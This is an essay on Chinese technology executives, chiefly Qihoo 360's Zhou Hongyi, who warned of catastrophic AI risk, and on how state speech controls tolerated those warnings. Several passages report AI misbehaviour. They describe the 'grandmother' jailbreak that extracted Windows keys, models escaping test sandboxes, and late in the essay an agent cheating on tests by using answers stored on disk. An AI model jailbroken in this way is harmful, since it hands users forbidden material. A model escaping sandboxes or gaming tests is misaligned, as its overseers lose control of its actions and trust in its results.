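# Chinese technology executives who warned of catastrophic AI risk, and what the toleration of their warnings shows

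## The question, and how public speech is controlled in China

Heads of Chinese technology companies seldom talk in public about artificial intelligence (AI) causing a catastrophe, while some of their American counterparts do so often. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, found a similar contrast in its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a record of what leaders of large AI developers have told the public about those risks. Much of the record consists of quotations from Anthropic and OpenAI spanning several years. The entry for Alibaba Cloud is one sentence, to the effect that the company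 and its leaders "rarely engage with the subject publicly".

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company Qihoo 360, is the best-known exception. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) takes its title from his forecast. Zhou kept his platform, and a year later a state newspaper still presented him as a national political adviser (Global Times, *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US*, 2024). In July 2026 he represented security companies at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai (Eastmoney, *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026*, 2026), and that October he called AI loss of control a certainty in a long podcast interview (TMTPost, *周鸿祎谈AI*, "Zhou Hongyi on AI"). Zhou should have faced consequences if talk of AI catastrophe endangers Chinese executives, and if it doesn't, his peers have some other reason for staying quiet.

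### Two explanations for the quiet

Executives may keep quiet because speaking could harm them politically. Yaqiu Wang (2026) makes a full case for this constraint explanation in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. She argues that Chinese founders understand that the state decides what AI is for, so they build products and leave the large questions alone. She traces this "I know my place" mentality to what happened to other executives: Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, dropped out of public view after criticising financial regulators, and more recently the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its sale to Meta.

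Neither case concerned AI risk. Ma had attacked regulators and Manus had agreed to a foreign takeover, so the cases show that the state can hurt an executive, but not whether warnings of catastrophe would provoke it to do so. There is more direct evidence from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval, according to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute. That instruction covered every subject, though, so it is hard to infer from DeepSeek's silence on catastrophe what its founder believes.

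The low-concern explanation is that executives are quiet because they do not think catastrophe is likely, near or their concern. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives the usual reasons for it. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Chinese companies have concentrated on applications such as driverless taxis and medical chatbots, while several American companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. According to China Daily, Zhou himself argued in March 2023 that China was two years behind the leading American model and had no reason to worry yet.

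An executive could reasonably be unworried about catastrophic AI risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, concluded that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous, according to The Korea Times. Executives can also be quiet about the risk without an authoritarian government. Leaders at Meta, an American company, rarely address extreme risks either, and Yann LeCun, long its chief AI scientist, dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S."

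The survey, though, is weaker support than it looks. KPMG asked the general public rather than executives, and it asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, not how likely extinction is. The Star adds that officials may be silencing pessimists, which would inflate the optimism the survey measured.

Custom may also play a part. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that executives dominate AI policy debates in the United States, whereas in China academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and business leaders do not share "that eagerness or ability to shape public debates". Sheehan does not say how much of this is a lack of eagerness, which would fit low concern, and how much is a lack of ability, which would fit constraint. Companies that are quiet in public may also still speak to officials. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer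 and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, after the internet regulator drafted very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied to soften them while scholars argued for changes in print. The final version adopted many of the suggestions.

Silence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the exceptions matter. When an executive does speak, we can observe whether the authorities visibly react. If any public talk of catastrophe brought a serious penalty, the few who spoke should have lost posts, accounts or positions. Even if they went unpunished, a narrower form of the constraint explanation could still be true, because the authorities might penalize only certain conclusions, such as a demand to halt Chinese AI development or an accusation against the Communist Party. Each speaker's proposals therefore matter as much as what happened to him.

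### Catastrophe, loss of control and the two texts of 2023

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means AI systems acting beyond effective human oversight, and most instances of it fall far short of catastrophe. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This loss of control caused no deaths. Zhou compares the difference to that between an escaped mouse, which is merely lost, and an escaped tiger, which is dangerous.

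Ambiguous Chinese terms also make the warnings harder to interpret. *Shikong* can also describe social or political disorder. When Xi Jinping warned Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", The Star reported the remark alongside official worries about jobs, mental health and the Party's grip on power, any of which he could have meant. *Anquan*, the word for safety, also means security. Sheehan points out that it covers both extreme risks and the censorship of sensitive political topics, so an executive who calls for AI *anquan* may mean either. Official documents are sometimes more explicit. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, issued under the internet regulator's guidance, raised the possibility of future AI competing with humans for control.

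Two international texts in 2023 gave executives everywhere an occasion to take sides. The pause letter of March, which the Future of Life Institute drafted, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to the South China Morning Post. The extinction statement of 30 May said in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

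The letter asked companies to pause, while the statement asked only that the risk be made a priority, so an executive could accept the danger and still refuse the pause. Zhou rejected the pause on the Chinese microblogging site Weibo the day after the letter appeared. The Future of Life Institute lists signatures on the extinction statement from leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A missing signature is weak evidence of fear. The list has none from Meta's leaders either, and in the United States the computational linguist Emily Bender mocked the statement as a distraction from data theft, energy use and bias.

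Risk speech means public statements that AI may do grave harm, whatever remedy the speaker proposes. It includes warnings from people who want a halt and from people who want more spending on defences.

### Who controls public speech

The Communist Party's propaganda department, which now calls itself the Publicity Department in English, is at the top of the system that controls public speech in China. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, a scholarly chapter, explains that the country's media regulators are government departments that follow the Publicity Department's directives. One regulator handles radio and television, another handles print, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles the internet. The CAC answers to a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

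In state media, control begins before publication. A journalist at a state-run outlet told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism, that her outlet's reports must meet the propaganda department's requirements and that some interviewees are given standard lines to deliver. "You can change the tone, but you can't change the meaning," she said. An executive's words in a state newspaper may therefore reflect an editor's needs as well as his own views. For online news, the CAC publishes a "whitelist" of sources that platforms may repost. The latest edition dropped *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a respected magazine that had recently run sensitive investigations, according to Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout*.

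Private companies own the major social media platforms. Unlike traditional outlets, the platforms have no "sponsor unit", an official body that stands behind the outlet, so they have more discretion over what to remove, though they use it under pressure. Weibo tells investors that it must verify its users' identities and report violations to the authorities. In September 2025 the CAC took action over content against the news app Toutiao, which ByteDance owns, and Alibaba's UCWeb, a week after similar action against Weibo, the video app Kuaishou and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025) reported that Toutiao welcomed the measure and promised a task force. Earlier that year the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than a million items after official urging, according to Freedom House,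 an American organisation that rates civil liberties.

A platform in this position has good reason to delete posts without waiting for an order. Wrongly keeping a post harms the company more than wrongly deleting one, so its moderators will tend to remove more than the state would have asked for. A deletion may therefore reflect a moderator's caution rather than an official's opinion. A post's survival is equally weak evidence, since it shows only that nobody with the power to remove the post thought it worth removing.

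The range of unwelcome speech has also widened. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* describes censors who police "gloomy emotions" as well as dissent. A strict moderator could plausibly apply such a rule to a forecast of human extinction. Yet Western writing on AI catastrophe does circulate in Chinese. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four such essays and found that only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four. Writers treated the politics as the sensitive part, softening or cutting passages that named China or the Party as an adversary.

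Officials can also use a summons called a *yuetan* (约谈), literally an appointed talk. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (2015) set the procedure for online news services, under which officials meet the person in charge and give a warning, point out problems or order the company to correct them. A report on the website of the Independent Chinese PEN Center, a writers' group, called such a meeting by its popular name, being asked to "drink tea". Some summonses are made public. Teng (2018) reported for Caixin that in November 2018 the agency announced it had met ten companies, including Baidu, Sina and NetEase, and demanded an immediate clean-up of "problematic accounts".

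But officials don't need to announce a private warning to an executive about an interview, and the executive has every reason not to mention it. Toleration therefore means only that the authorities could be expected to know of a statement and that no sanction is visible. It does not imply approval or rule out a private warning.

### What an executive stands to lose

A Chinese technology company depends on officials at nearly every stage. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Regulation of internet content services in China(Ⅰ)*, it needs a telecoms licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or its local office before it offers any internet content service. Providers of recommendation algorithms must register them with the CAC, which later adapted the registration system for generative AI. The CAC also polices online speech, so the same agency has power over both what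 is said online and an AI company's products.

Companies are also vulnerable to state pressure when they list shares. Singer and Sheehan write that during the crackdown that began in 2020, the authorities suspended the payments company Ant Group's listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State entities took board seats in some companies. Beijing also steers private business through government procurement, subsidies and state-backed finance, according to Yaqiu Wang. A security company may have the state as both customer and partner. Zhou says, for example, that 360 has caught about 60 foreign military-backed hacking groups on China's behalf.

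Some executives also have a role in the political system. Zhou has sat on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body of Party officials, business people, scientists and others. It makes no laws, and its members are selected rather than popularly elected. A seat gives a member access and prestige, which he would lose if he embarrassed the leadership. It may also protect him, since officials already know him and can correct him in private.

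All this gives an executive strong reasons to self-censor, that is, to withhold a view out of fear of the consequences, without being ordered to. Whether he needs to withhold warnings of AI catastrophe depends partly on how settled the official line is. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, argues that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway where top-level policy is not yet clear. Zhou may have had such leeway, since his first warning came 19 months before the AI Safety Governance Framework described a loss-of-control scenario.

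### Which warnings count

A case is relevant if the speaker holds or held a senior or technical post in a Chinese technology company, made the statement in public, and named a grave harm from AI. Statements by university scientists and remarks in confidential interviews do not meet these criteria, but both are useful for comparison. A call for AI to be "safe and controllable" does not qualify on its own, because it names no harm and repeats a phrase that officials use.

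The rule also permits warnings about everyday harms such as job losses, which are distinct from warnings of catastrophe. Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a warning about jobs at a state-backed conference in 2025, saying that AI would eventually free people from work entirely and shake society to its core. Yaqiu Wang finds that worries about job losses and scams can appear in Chinese public debate, especially when the speaker presents them as a matter of responsible governance. When a Chinese court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker because AI had taken his job, the case was widely discussed. The authorities treat such speech unevenly, however. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, and state media have likened taxi drivers' fears for their livelihoods to the Luddite movement.

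If an executive warns of unemployment or fraud and goes unpunished, we therefore learn little about what would happen to one who warned of extinction. A single speech often contains several kinds of warning. In the remarks that made him known for this subject, Zhou talked about both hackers using ChatGPT to write phishing e-mails and a threat to the human race, but only the second is a warning of catastrophe.

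## What Zhou Hongyi said about AI in 2023

Zhou talked about the dangers of AI well before ChatGPT. In May 2019 he told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that AI, as a fast-growing technology, needed attention to its safety, ethics and morality, according to China Daily's *Quotable quotes from business leaders at 3rd WIC* (2019). *Why AI Needs Human Ethics*, a summary of the speech on the developers' site 21CTO, adds his warning that AI systems without "humanistic thinking" could become tragic. He gave fairly modest examples, asking who should take over an unmanned system when its sensors fail or an attacker compromises them, and pointing to facial recognition that inherits flaws from its training data. He proposed that security firms attack AI systems before their release, which 360 was already bringing in hackers to do. He does not speak of a threat to humanity as a whole in either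 account.

### From the February warning to the pause letter

Zhou gave this warning on 23 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The news site The Paper reported his remarks, and Shi paraphrased that report for the English service of Yicai, a financial news group. Shi didn't quote Zhou directly, so it is unclear how strong his forecast was. In Shi's headline, ChatGPT "could" threaten mankind, but in the text it is "likely" to develop the kind of self-awareness that would make it a threat within two to three years.

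Zhou said that earlier AI matched keywords to existing answers, whereas ChatGPT answered flexibly, as a person would. He argued that its hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, would give it abilities that its designers could not predict. This does not show that a model would become self-aware or that a self-aware model would be hostile, and neither Shi's account nor reports of Zhou's later speeches that year contain an argument for either claim.

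The rest of his remarks were about China's opportunity. He said technology like ChatGPT would decide whether China caught up with other nations or fell behind over the next decade. He thought Chinese companies were closer to Microsoft and Google than people imagined, and that the country should fully support their work. He hoped they would have world-leading chatbots in two to three years, the same period he gave for the threat to the human race.

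Zhou could ask the state for safeguards in early March, when CPPCC members like him submit proposals to the annual session. *Entrepreneurs' proposals and suggestions for 2023 two sessions* (Ma, 2023) lists his requests: an alliance of large technology companies and research institutes to create a Chinese "Microsoft + Open AI", digital security centres for cities, and online software services for small firms modelled on 360's own practice. Jiemian News' *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* adds a request for open-source projects to build large models. Neither report includes any measure against self-aware AI, which he had warned about less than two weeks before.

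Zhou returned to the forecast, however, on 25 March at the China Development Forum, which is hosted by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet. He predicted that the versions from GPT-6 to GPT-8 would "develop consciousness and become a new life form", according to China Banking News. He said large models might then upgrade themselves exponentially and present humans with "unpredictable security challenges". In the same speech he ranked GPT above the internet and the iPhone, compared language models to power plants that use data as coal, and said that AI would not cause severe unemployment in the near future.

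Five days later, Zhou responded to the pause letter on Weibo. In *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*, Liu (2023) reported in China Daily that Zhou had dismissed the letter's concerns and considered a failure to develop such models the biggest security risk. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quoted him at more length. Zhou said that he was in the security business but firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". He also said that people who worked together with GPT would become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

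Both of these state outlets left out a passage that appeared in the South China Morning Post, so someone who read only the state press that day would have taken Zhou for a plain optimist. Jiang quoted Zhou's prediction, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would become conscious "and even evolve into a new species". Zhou wrote that "no one has a definitive answer" to how humans should handle the resulting security challenges.

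Zhou clearly rejected any slowing of Chinese development but was vaguer about whether OpenAI should stop, so it is too simple to say that he opposed the pause. He estimated that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, so a halt above that level would not have affected them, and he said that it would not hinder China. According to the Global Times headline, he said that AI development in general "should not stop", and in the text he says that the evolution of AI is no longer subject to individual will.

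### Smaller dangers from May to August

Reports of Zhou's speeches over the following months contain no mention of conscious machines. When he returned to the World Intelligence Congress on 18 May, he announced an era of "super AI" and predicted that every Chinese city and government department would have its own large model. China Daily's *360 Security Group founder*, a short summary of the speech, includes no warning.

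On 13 June 360 released its own model, Zhinao, or "Smart Brain". Zhou had said that ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models, but at the launch he announced, "I want to take back that statement" (Li, *360 releases Smart Brain*). He now estimated that Chinese models had drawn level with GPT-3.5 and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination" (Lv, 2023, *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*). In March the two-year gap had been his reason for not worrying yet, but neither report of the launch mentions any change in his view of the risks.

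Two weeks later he shared a stage in Shandong province with the heads of Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business. Lv and Liu reported in *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses ‘See Eye to Eye’* (2023) that he wanted language models to be secure, reliable and controllable, and to serve people as assistants. He posted a photograph of the three men with the caption "We three pals see eye to eye." According to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023), he raised the problems of data security, untrustworthy content, high cost and a lack of industry knowledge. Other executives could easily agree with this list, since every company selling models to businesses faced the same problems.

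Zhou's best-known phrase of the summer came on 2 July, at the Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing, which the CAC co-organised. He advised government bodies and companies to "keep LLMs (large language models) in a cage". Shen explains in *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be ‘kept in a cage’* that Zhou thought the models were still "unreliable", so organisations should keep them separate from their existing business systems and use them as a "co-pilot". Models built into complicated applications straight away could be hard to restrain. Though the phrase sounds alarming, this is ordinary caution about new software, and it concerns loss of control only in a mild sense.

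The rest of the speech was about selling models to organisations. Gao's *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* reports that Zhou saw the real opportunity in the enterprise market and argued that customers should run smaller, specialised models privately so that internal knowledge didn't leak. He also wanted language model development tied to national strategy. China Daily's *Quotable quotes at the 2023 Global Digital Economy Conference* (2023) included his line about a coming "dance of 10,000 models" and a call for China to seize the opportunity.

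On 9 August he spoke at ISC 2023, an internet security conference. According to the Chinese-language Global Times, he said that AI was creating more security problems, and more complicated ones, than people had expected. One example was the "grandmother loophole". ChatGPT refuses a direct request for pirated Windows serial numbers, but writes out ten if the user says that his grandmother used to recite them as a lullaby and asks for a description of the scene. Zhou also warned that a model that confidently invents answers could be disastrous if it misread a medical scan as showing cancer.

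Zhou proposed using a second, smaller AI model as a guard. It would not need great ability or any knowledge of crime, because it would only classify users' requests and the main model's answers and filter out dangerous ones. He said this would solve the problem to some extent. He also described a 360 model that used the company's records of past cyberattacks to tell real attacks from false alarms. He said its accuracy had passed 96% and that 360 would put it into service once it passed 99%.

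The strongest language in that article came from the newspaper, which wrote in its introduction that generative AI might even bring a devastating disaster upon human society if it went out of control (*shikong*). Nothing it quoted from Zhou went that far.

| Date in 2023 | Harm named | Whose system | Cause | Remedy | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Self-aware AI threatens the human race; phishing and other cybercrime | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Abilities that designers cannot predict; hackers' misuse | Full support for Chinese models; automatic detection of AI-made attacks | Readers of The Paper | Shi |
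| 25 March | A new life form; unpredictable security challenges | GPT-6 to GPT-8, then large models in general | Consciousness and self-upgrading | China should catch up | A forum hosted by a State Council research centre | China Banking News |
| 30 March | A new species; falling behind as the greatest security risk | GPT-6 to GPT-8 | An exponential leap in the technology | Keep building Chinese models | Weibo users | Jiang; Global Times; Liu |
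| 18 May | None in the summary | – | – | China should catch up | Congress in Tianjin | China Daily |
| 26 June | Data leaks, untrustworthy content | Public general-purpose models | Too little fit with each industry | Specialised, controllable models | World Internet Conference event | Lv and Liu; China Daily |
| 2 July | Models that are hard to restrain; data leaks | Any language model in an organisation | Unreliable models built straight into operations | A "cage": separation, co-pilot use, private deployment | Government bodies and companies | Shen; Gao |
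| 9 August | Evaded safeguards, false medical answers | ChatGPT as the example | Users trick models; models invent answers | Small guard models | Security conference | Chinese Global Times |

### Whether February and March contradict each other

Zhou's forecast and advice were much the same in February and March. In February he expected ChatGPT to become self-aware and wanted China to build such systems. In the last week of March he expected GPT-6 to GPT-8 to become conscious and still wanted China to build. His Weibo post of 30 March predicted a new species, so if he changed his mind about the danger, he did so after that. The appearance of a reversal comes largely from headlines. Yicai's February headline was about the threat, while China Daily's March headline was about it being too early to worry.

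Zhou's timing did change. He had first said two to three years, and now he gave a range of future GPT versions. GPT-4 had come out only that month, and nobody outside OpenAI could know when a GPT-6 would follow. Zhou may have been pushing the danger further off, or he may have thought the two estimates meant the same thing. Either way, a forecast based on version numbers is harder to prove wrong than one with a deadline.

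Zhou's remark that it was "too early to worry about the risks" is hard to reconcile with his forecast that an American chatbot might threaten the human race within three years. Such a chatbot would endanger people in China too, so his estimate that Chinese companies were two years behind is reassuring only about harm from Chinese models. Liu and Global Times both report the remark next to that estimate, so he may have meant only that Chinese developers needn't worry yet about their own products. If so, he was consistent, but he didn't address the larger danger from American ones. If he meant AI risk in general, he contradicted his forecast.

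Zhou's statements can be read as a single position, that the danger is real but foreign and distant, and that China must build AI to be secure. He gave reasons for the last part in an interview with the portal NetEase that survives in a rough English translation, Yuan's *Dialogue with Zhou Hongyi*. He said that a country cannot give up an industrial revolution over some safety issues, and that engineers cannot secure a model they treat as a black box, whereas a company that builds its own will come to understand the principles and may find better protections. If he also believed that nobody's will could stop AI from evolving, a pause would have looked futile to him. Someone with these views can sincerely fear AI and still want his country to develop it quickly.

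The words "foreign and distant" fit the record less well. Two to three years is not distant, and in February Zhou hoped China would lead the world in such chatbots by then. On his own premises, Chinese models would at that point be about as dangerous as OpenAI's. He never drew that conclusion in the reported speeches, even after saying in June that the gap was closing faster than expected. The argument that China must build to be secure explains his advice, but not why he so rarely discussed the danger from Chinese systems. He came closest to recommending restraint with the cage, which would slow customers' adoption of models but leave companies free to develop them.

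### A security company with a model to sell

Zhou also had commercial reasons to talk about AI. 360 expected to report a net loss of 2.5 billion yuan ($362 million) for 2022, and its revenue had fallen by about 13%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese cybersecurity giant 360 jumps* (2023). Investors liked its move into AI. On 7 February, 16 days before the warning, the shares rose by the exchange's daily limit of 10%, to 8.02 yuan, after the company revealed plans for a chatbot, according to Dou's *Chinese Internet Security Giant 360 Soars on Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023). On 30 March they closed at 16.85 yuan, more than double the 7 February price.

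The day before the Weibo post, Zhou had demonstrated a prototype of 360's model. It often gave wrong answers, including a count of Lionel Messi's goals for Argentina that was two short. The call to stop training systems beyond GPT-4 came up during the demonstration, according to Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model*. 360's shares briefly hit the daily limit again on the 30th. Zhou had an obvious commercial motive for what he said about the pause, since supporting slower development that day would have meant arguing against the product that had just excited his investors.

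Commercial interest explains Zhou's forecast of catastrophe less well. 360's share price rose on news of the company's products in February, March and June, but there is no sign that talk of a new species helped it. The company could sell protection against phishing, data leaks and tricked chatbots, but not against a conscious machine. Still, the forecast advertised how powerful the technology was. In one speech at the China Development Forum, Zhou predicted a new life form and ranked GPT above the iPhone. Both claims would make a listener take GPT more seriously.

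The vendor reading also predicts the change after March. Before Zhinao launched, Zhou was mostly describing the dangers of OpenAI's systems. By July he was talking to organisations that might buy models from companies like his, about problems a supplier could fix. But the reports are too selective to prove that he dropped the larger warning. China Daily's page of quotations from the July conference omits the advice about the cage, so the lack of a warning in its summary of the May speech is weak evidence that he gave none.

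Zhou also tended to pair a danger with something 360 could supply before and after 2023. In 2019 it was attack testing. In 2024 he proposed security evaluations for large models, as 360's *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访* ("China Daily and others publish interviews with CPPCC member Zhou Hongyi") records. In 2026 he called an Anthropic model a "cyber nuclear weapon" while pitching his company's answer to it, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026). This habit is a good reason to discount the urgency of his warnings, but not to conclude that he made them up, since a man who has spent his career in computer security could easily believe in the dangers he is paid to guard against.

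## How Zhou's warnings were received and what followed

The Paper and Yicai, which both belong to state-owned media groups in Shanghai, spread Zhou's forecast of February 2023. Shi's article for Yicai included no reply from a critic or an official. The next day, science ministry officials promised at a press conference to keep giving AI strong support. Their minister, Wang Zhigang, said that ChatGPT raised the question of "how to deal with it ethically". Global Times reported both remarks a month later but did not connect either to Zhou's forecast.

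No official rebuttal, public ridicule or deleted post concerning the forecast has come to light. This is only weak evidence that nobody objected, because a deleted Weibo post from early 2023 would leave little trace. Zhou did face public criticism on other subjects. In an August 2024 headline listed by the technology site DoNews, a former marketing chief of the carmaker Avatr mocked him as unfit to judge cars. People willing to say that could presumably have ridiculed his forecast about self-aware chatbots too, if they had thought it worth the trouble.

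In the national state newspapers, Liu's China Daily article and a Global Times article both led with Zhou's rejection of the pause letter in March. Global Times also reported that Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher, agreed that nobody should halt technological progress. People outside China also opposed the pause. Jiang reported that Andrew Ng, one of the best-known AI researchers in the United States, called it "a terrible idea".

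Global Times left out Zhou's prediction of a new species, though it probably could have printed it, since the same article quoted the letter's question about "non-human minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The editors may have cut the prediction because it complicated a simple story in which foreigners worry about AI and a Chinese entrepreneur builds it. The newspaper's Chinese edition made a similar division that December. In a review of the year, *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪* ("ChatGPT fires the first shot of the large-model boom"), Zhao and Liu (2023) quoted Zhou on China's distance from GPT-4 and on the country's many industries that could use AI, but quoted the international experts behind the extinction statement on the danger of human extinction.

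The Chinese-language Global Times had carried its own warning of a devastating disaster in August, in its coverage of the ISC 2023 security conference. It named an honorary chairman but no organiser, so it is unclear from the coverage whether 360 ran the event. Luo Fengying, a deputy head of the internet regulator's cybersecurity bureau, also spoke there. She worried about inaccurate output, models with the wrong values, and foreign training data that broke Chinese law. Six months after Zhou's warning, an official from the agency that polices online speech was willing to appear at the same conference as him and talk about AI's dangers, though not the one he had become known for warning about.

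### Zhou's seat and 360's business

Zhou kept his place in the CPPCC. Jiemian News identified him as a member of its 14th National Committee in early 2023, and the Hong Kong news service etnet, in *周鴻禕：聚焦人工智能「六力模型」建設* (2026), still did so on 4 March 2026. Each committee serves for five years, so this shows that nobody removed him, but the decision on whether to reappoint him is not due until 2028. His priorities for the 2026 session were computing capacity for running models, a public platform for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software) and the wide use of secure agents. The etnet report does not mention loss of control.

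State media stayed friendly to Zhou. In July 2023, China Daily ran a profile of him, *360 Security chief's digital twin sign of innovation* (Ma, 2023), prompted by a digital copy of him that 360 had made. "If he is wrong, then he takes all the fault," Zhou joked. In March 2026 he gave a keynote on agents at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large annual technology gathering in Beijing, according to etnet.

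Regulators did not visibly obstruct 360's AI products either. According to Ma, the company announced in mid-2023 that its language model was the first to pass an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose licences 360 needs. The result shows that a body close to a ministry was willing to endorse 360's model within about four months of Zhou's warning, though permission to offer a chatbot to the public depends on the internet regulator.

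It is unclear whether 360 gained or lost government contracts after February 2023, but it kept up technical dealings with the authorities. In March 2026, according to DoNews, it reported a serious flaw in a popular AI agent to China's national vulnerability database. That July, Sina's promotional article *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* ("Zhou Hongyi on the escape of OpenAI's agents", 2026) claimed that regulators had confirmed nearly 200 of the flaws that 360's software had found.

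Investors showed no sign of expecting retaliation. Yicai Global reported that 360's shares closed 2.4% higher on the day Zhou posted about the pause letter, and according to Li they closed 5.49% higher when the company opened its model to public testing in June. But both gains followed product news, so they are weak evidence of how investors viewed his forecast.

The headlines on DoNews's page from 2024 to 2026 mention no official sanction. They do mention a December 2025 accusation of false accounting, made by the former head of a company that 360 had bought. 360 denied the accusation, which was unrelated to AI, and threatened legal action.

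The US government, rather than China's, has penalised 360. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the firms named on it. The News International's *New AI weapon?* reported in June 2026 that 360 was still on a US blacklist over alleged links to the Chinese military and intelligence agencies, ties the company denies. The listing came three years before Zhou's warning, so it can't have been a response. It may have helped him at home, since it is hard to accuse a man whose company is under American sanctions of spreading American fears on America's behalf.

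### His warnings from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 Zhou was still talking about dangers that a security company could address. He told China Daily that language models had security weaknesses and that criminals could use AI to write attack software and build phishing websites. He said traditional defences could not cope, so defenders needed AI too. The same day, he announced that customers who bought 360's standard products would get its security model free.

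By the spring of 2026, Zhou's warnings had turned to AI agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent nicknamed "the lobster", had become a craze in China. Zhou warned that it might hallucinate and delete every file on a computer's main drive, according to China Review News' *“龍蝦”爆紅* ("The lobster takes off", 2026). He added that he was working on a similar agent that would be easier to use.

Later that month he predicted that the world would soon have ten billion such agents, which he called ten billion "new species". In 2023 he had used nearly the same words for future versions of GPT. He now expected the new species to have identities and an internet of their own, and he advised people to learn to manage them, since those who couldn't might become appendages of AI. World Journal's *360集團周鴻禕：未來全球將誕生百億個「龍蝦」智能體* (2026), drawing on a report in The Paper, includes a more unsettling remark made on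 the same stage by the novelist Liu Cixin, who said that once AI took over most decisions, the world would no longer be under humans' absolute control.

In June Zhou turned to Mythos, the Anthropic model that he called a cyber nuclear weapon. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he argued that nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war because each could deter the other, and that China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability" in cyberspace. Otherwise, he said, the United States could search Chinese systems for weaknesses while China remained blind. This warning was about one country controlling a powerful AI rather than about nobody being able to control it. 360 responded with Tulongfeng, a tool that Zhou said had already found 3,432 vulnerabilities, though The Decoder noted that no independent test supported his claims.

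Loss of control in the proper sense came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated security test and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share code and models. According to Sina, Zhou called this a watershed. He corrected people who took it for the awakening of a hostile machine, saying that the agents had no self-awareness or malice. They were pursuing a goal by means that nobody could foresee, he said, and this made them a more pressing danger than the hostile machines of science fiction. The Sina article then praised companies with experience in both AI and security, and described 360's products at length. By then, Tulongfeng's count had risen to more than 6,000.

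Zhou gave his fullest account of the danger in the podcast interview of October 2026. He told TMTPost that developers train models by rewarding them for reaching goals, so every model tends to use any means available. Developers then add moral rules, he said, but a strong enough goal overrides them. In 360's own tests, an agent would cheat if it found the answers stored elsewhere on the disk. He then imagined a government asking AI to stop global warming and the AI concluding that human beings are one of the variables. He did not think today's systems were likely to cause anything so serious. He proposed that other AI agents keep watch and have the power to halt any agent that misbehaves.

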